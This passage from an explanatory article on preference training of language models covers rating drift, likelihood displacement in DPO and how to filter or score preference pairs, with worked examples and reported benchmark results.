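A "bad" label from 2024 therefore doesn't mean the same as one from 2023. Critics of ratings would expect this drift. Unchanged models can serve as anchors to correct for it. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in standards from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted the change from its results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

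Ties have at least two sources: evenly matched models and the type of question. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties on Chatbot Arena are most common between evenly matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the stronger model's lead. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that draws are about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions, with a nearly equal increase on highly objective ones. Two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France, so a tie on that question gives little evidence of which model is better. Leaving draws out of the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3 per cent in three data sets.

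### How a correct label can lower the preferred response's probability

Some labels are wrong or leave out something the developer needs to know. Training can also go wrong when the label is right, because the loss function rewards the wrong change to the model. Similar pairs can cause this in direct preference optimisation.

DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, its loss is

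$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with each response's return replaced by β times the change in its log-probability. Developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. Halving the probability of both responses leaves the loss unchanged, just as adding a constant to both returns would. But the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so if both of these fall, the probability of some other response must rise. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

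An example with three one-word answers shows how this happens. Before producing a word, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, h. Each word in its vocabulary has its own list, W. To get a word's score, the model multiplies the matching entries of W and h and adds the results. The word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

Suppose each list has two entries, with (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". The first entry roughly separates denial from agreement. To make "No" more probable relative to "Never", DPO moves h in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never", which is (1, 1). Moving h by (1, 1) changes the score for "No" by −2 + 1 = −1, the score for "Never" by −3 and the score for "Yes" by 2 + 1 = 3. The table shows the probabilities after this move and after a move of (−1, 0),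 the direction for preferring "No" to "Yes".

| Word | Before training | After preferring "No" to "Never" | After preferring "No" to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 11% | 56% |
| Never | 20% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Yes | 10% | 88% | 0.1% |

The label in the third column is reasonable, and training on it with β at 0.1 reduced the loss from 0.69 to 0.60. "No" went from being 3.5 times as probable as "Never" to 26 times. But the model now answers "Yes". "No" and "Never" both express denial, so subtracting one list from the other cancels most of what they share, and what remains happens to point towards "Yes". In the last column, "No" also becomes less probable, but the word that overtakes it means much the same thing, so the displacement is harmless.

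Razin and colleagues observed this in language models. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to agree or disagree with a statement in a single word, using one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 to 1 per cent at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In Gemma-2B it fell from 65 to 44 per cent. Mislabelled or conflicting data can't explain these drops, because each model was trained on a single, correctly labelled pair at a time.

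### Which similar pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings. Let S⁺ be the sum of the embeddings along the preferred response, and S⁻ the sum along the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point the same way, and the second subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. According to the theory, pairs with higher scores cause more displacement.

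To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in standard data sets by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more the preferred responses fell in probability, though they became more probable where scores were lowest. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, had suggested that pairs with few differences in wording caused the drop. In Razin and colleagues' test, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Two responses can therefore look quite different to an annotator and still be similar in the way that leads to displacement. CHES scores also tend to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, so they partly reflect length.

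In one safety experiment, this made models refuse fewer unsafe requests, although the training was meant to make them refuse more. The models already refused most unsafe requests before training. A model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model preferred refusals to answers. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT.

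The results were similar when the researchers chose between two refusals at random, so poor judgement about which refusal was better does not explain the drop. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced refusals. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, mostly pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, prevented the drop. The harm depends on the kind of data, though. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there.

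### Changing the loss

One remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to raise the probability of given responses. In the example, this loss for "No" rises from −log 0.70, or 0.36, before training to −log 0.11, or about 2.2, afterwards. That increase is far larger than the 0.1 fall in the DPO loss, so a combined loss would strongly penalise the move towards "Yes". DPO-Positive and several other variants include such a term. In the refusal experiment, adding one to ordinary DPO also stopped refusals from falling, though filtering the pairs raised them further.

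Later work changes the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that this penalty must satisfy to prevent displacement, and proposes a loss called SquaredPO that satisfies it. SquaredPO performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks and caused less displacement. The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, and most of the evaluation used one model and one data set. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) instead proposes a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

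*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also changes the probability of responses with related meanings elsewhere in the data. If the rejected answer to one medical question resembles the preferred answer to another, training against the rejected answer could make the preferred one less probable, even if neither pair contains two similar responses. A filter that scores each pair separately would not detect this.

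### Filtering pairs by difficulty

Filtering is simpler than designing a new loss, but researchers disagree about which pairs to remove. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 response pairs scored by AI models. The two scores differ by less than 1 point in roughly half the pairs. They divided the pairs into three groups by this difference and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on the group with the widest differences produced the best model, and training on the group with the narrowest produced the worst.

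A method called MixDPO first applied DPO to the pairs with larger differences, from easiest to hardest, and then fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses from the 7,387 closest pairs, whose differences were below 0.5. It was tested on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO won 14.4 per cent of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 9.4 per cent, after an adjustment for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Fine-tuning on the closest pairs gave a higher adjusted win rate than dropping them.

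On Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge, the same model scored lower with MixDPO (16.6) than with DPO (20.4). The gain on AlpacaEval 2 also depended heavily on the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on about half the pairs instead of the closest tenth, the adjusted win rate fell to 3.8 per cent, almost exactly where the model had started.

Pang and colleagues conclude that close pairs contain useful information if the objective suits them. But fine-tuning never uses the rejected response, so the gain shows that the preferred responses were worth imitating and does not show that the comparisons were informative. If two responses are nearly equal, fine-tuning on the rejected one might have worked almost as well, which would be easy to test. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an ambiguous pair may provide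 useful local information even when it is unsuitable for a loss like DPO's.

Other filters measure difficulty by what a trained model already predicts. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) warns of the risks of difficult examples. According to Pang and colleagues, its method, SelectiveDPO, removes pairs that have a high DPO loss when held out of training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gap, where the gap is β times the difference inside the brackets of the DPO loss. These rules are nearly opposite. A gap of 2 in favour of the preferred response gives a loss of 0.13, no gap gives 0.69, and a gap of 2 in favour of the rejected response gives 2.13. Ranking pairs from smallest to largest gap is therefore the same as ranking them from highest to lowest loss, if both are computed with the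 same model and the gap is allowed to be negative.

A model can disagree with a label because the annotator was wrong or because the model has something to learn. Removing such pairs makes sense when annotator error is common, but not when the model could often learn from them. The loss alone can't distinguish the two cases, but new labels on a sample of high-loss pairs could. When Pang and colleagues ran SelectiveDPO themselves, the filter did better than DPO in one setting and much worse than DPO in another. With one Llama-3-8B model, its unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.4 per cent, against 16.8 for DPO. With a more heavily trained version of the model and different data, it was 1.1 per cent, against 20.3 for DPO.

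### Evidence that the preferred response should be good

A preferred response can still be bad, so a language model trained on it might learn to give bad responses. Two studies from 2025 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether this happens, although both ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, gathered five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then held one response in each preference pair fixed and varied the other. The table gives adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

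| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Replacing the best preferred response with a low-quality one reduced the win rate by nearly 11 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one reduced it by only 3.

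These changes alter both the quality of the responses and the gap between them, so Pan and colleagues also measured the two effects separately. Improving the preferred responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 points on the reward model's scale, with the preferred responses held constant, raised the win rate by only 0.8 points. They conclude that DPO works mainly by teaching the model what a good response is like.

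They support this with a theorem. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, DPO produces π_w, the distribution of preferred responses, so the trained model is only as good as those responses. Pan and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect much more than this from DPO in general.

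Their formula does allow more, however. Suppose that there are three possible responses, bad, fair and good, and that the reference model gives them equal probability. Suppose also that they make up 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the preferred responses, and 80, 19 and 1 per cent of the rejected ones. The ratios of preferred to rejected shares are then about 0.6, 2.1 and 10, so with β at 1 the trained model gives the good response 79 per cent of the time. This happens because the good response, though only a tenth of the preferred responses, was preferred ten times as often as it was rejected. A smaller β would raise its probability further.

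### Gains from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In one experiment, they removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as might be expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

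A simpler experiment shows the direction of learning more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81. With the labels reversed, the average was 1.1. Training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1.

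This is strong evidence that a model can learn from a relative label even when both responses fall short of what it already does. It also supports the critics on a different point, because the labels indicated that more headings were better but not how many were enough, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. A developer who wanted eight headings would have needed a pair in which a response with eight was preferred to one with twenty, or some other information about where to stop.

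Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a practical scale. The original recipe for Tülu 3 uses strong models to write responses to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score them. The researchers instead took every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, and every rejected one from its 1.5B version, without having anyone or any model judge the pairs. GPT-4o would have chosen the same winner about 80 per cent of the time.

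| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

Qwen 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the model being trained. Qwen 1.5B averaged 45.8, but training the model to prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses to those of an even weaker model still helped.

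Geng and colleagues use a simplified theory to explain how two poor teachers can improve a better student. Suppose the task is to sort points into two classes, and each model is an arrow that is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. The student is right 80 per cent of the time, one teacher 60 per cent and the other 53 per cent. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, along the difference between their arrows. This difference points partly in the true direction because the better teacher's arrow has more of that direction in it. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are usually unrelated to the student's own. Geng and colleagues prove that the student then improves with high probability if training stops at the right time.

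### Whether the two findings conflict

Pan and colleagues' own results include a version of the other finding. Training on pairs in which a low-quality response was preferred to one of the worst doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 12.7 to 25.8. Pairs whose preferred response was high-quality helped more.

The studies also agree that widening the gap soon stops helping. When Geng and colleagues trained models on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have found that widening the gap had little effect because most of their pairs were already past that point.

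The studies still disagree about how good the preferred responses should be. Geng and colleagues found that improving them helped until they were about as good as the model's own responses, with little benefit beyond that. Pan and colleagues found steady improvement up to the best responses available. But they ranked responses only against each other, so their "low" and "medium" responses may have been worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT could already write. If so, much of the improvement they found came from raising responses toward the model's own level, where Geng and colleagues also found a benefit. Scoring the starting model's own responses with the same reward model would show whether this is the case.

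DPO's advantage over fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone also depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, Pan and colleagues got almost the same result from fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses (35.8) as from DPO on the best and worst (36.5). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, DPO scored 62.2 and fine-tuning 57.1. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, DPO scored 77.4 and fine-tuning 74.1. The rejected responses therefore seem to have helped on these two benchmarks. Geng and colleagues, who averaged over many benchmarks, found a larger advantage for DPO. Training their model to prefer a 3B model's responses to weaker ones improved it more than fine-tuning it on a 72B model's responses.

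Training on pairs of very good responses can make a model worse. When Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model to prefer responses from the 72B Qwen model to those from the 32B or 14B version, it performed worse than before. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the model's own, and both became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. The preference labels may have been mostly right, and the preferred responses were excellent, so this looks like another failure of the objective. Fine-tuning would probably avoid the problem, since fine-tuning on responses from stronger models improved the 8B model.

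### Adding absolute information

Many language-model data sets already contain the absolute judgements that critics say comparisons lack. As Pang and colleagues note, developers typically build pairs for DPO by having a language model score several responses, then labelling the higher-scoring one as preferred. Once the scores are discarded, a pair scored 4.5 and 4 is labelled the same way as a pair scored 1.5 and 1. MixDPO uses the scores, but only the difference between them. A developer could easily use the absolute scores as well, for example by fine-tuning only on preferred responses that score above a threshold. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this would help if the scores are reliable.

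Llama 2's safety labels are an early example of a developer collecting absolute information from people alongside comparisons. Meta used them to exclude pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, but kept the 35 per cent of pairs in which both responses were unsafe.

When a program can check the answers to a task, developers can train without preference labels. They can instead use a verifiable reward, such as 1 if a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Two wrong answers both get 0, so training doesn't favor either one merely for being less wrong. The full Tülu 3 recipe, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, adds a stage of reinforcement learning on such rewards after DPO. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes training on rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. Both recipes are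 for openly released models and may not represent how companies train closed models in 2026.

A pass-or-fail reward has the opposite weakness to a comparison, because it can't rank two programs that both pass. The tournaments between software-engineering attempts in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* can rank them. Pass-or-fail rewards are also hard to use when a test program can't check the result, such as whether a poem is moving or a piece of advice is tactful. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a language model checks one at a time. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 3 points for recommending urgent care, 2 for asking about other medicines and 1 for plain language. A response that earns 1 of the 6 points would win a comparison with one that earns none, but its low score shows that it is still poor.

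Developers can also combine rubrics with comparisons. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a version of the model that ranks responses by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. The rubrics specify what counts as better, but a ranking alone does not show whether the top response is good enough. To judge that, a developer has to keep the score on each criterion and decide what total to accept.
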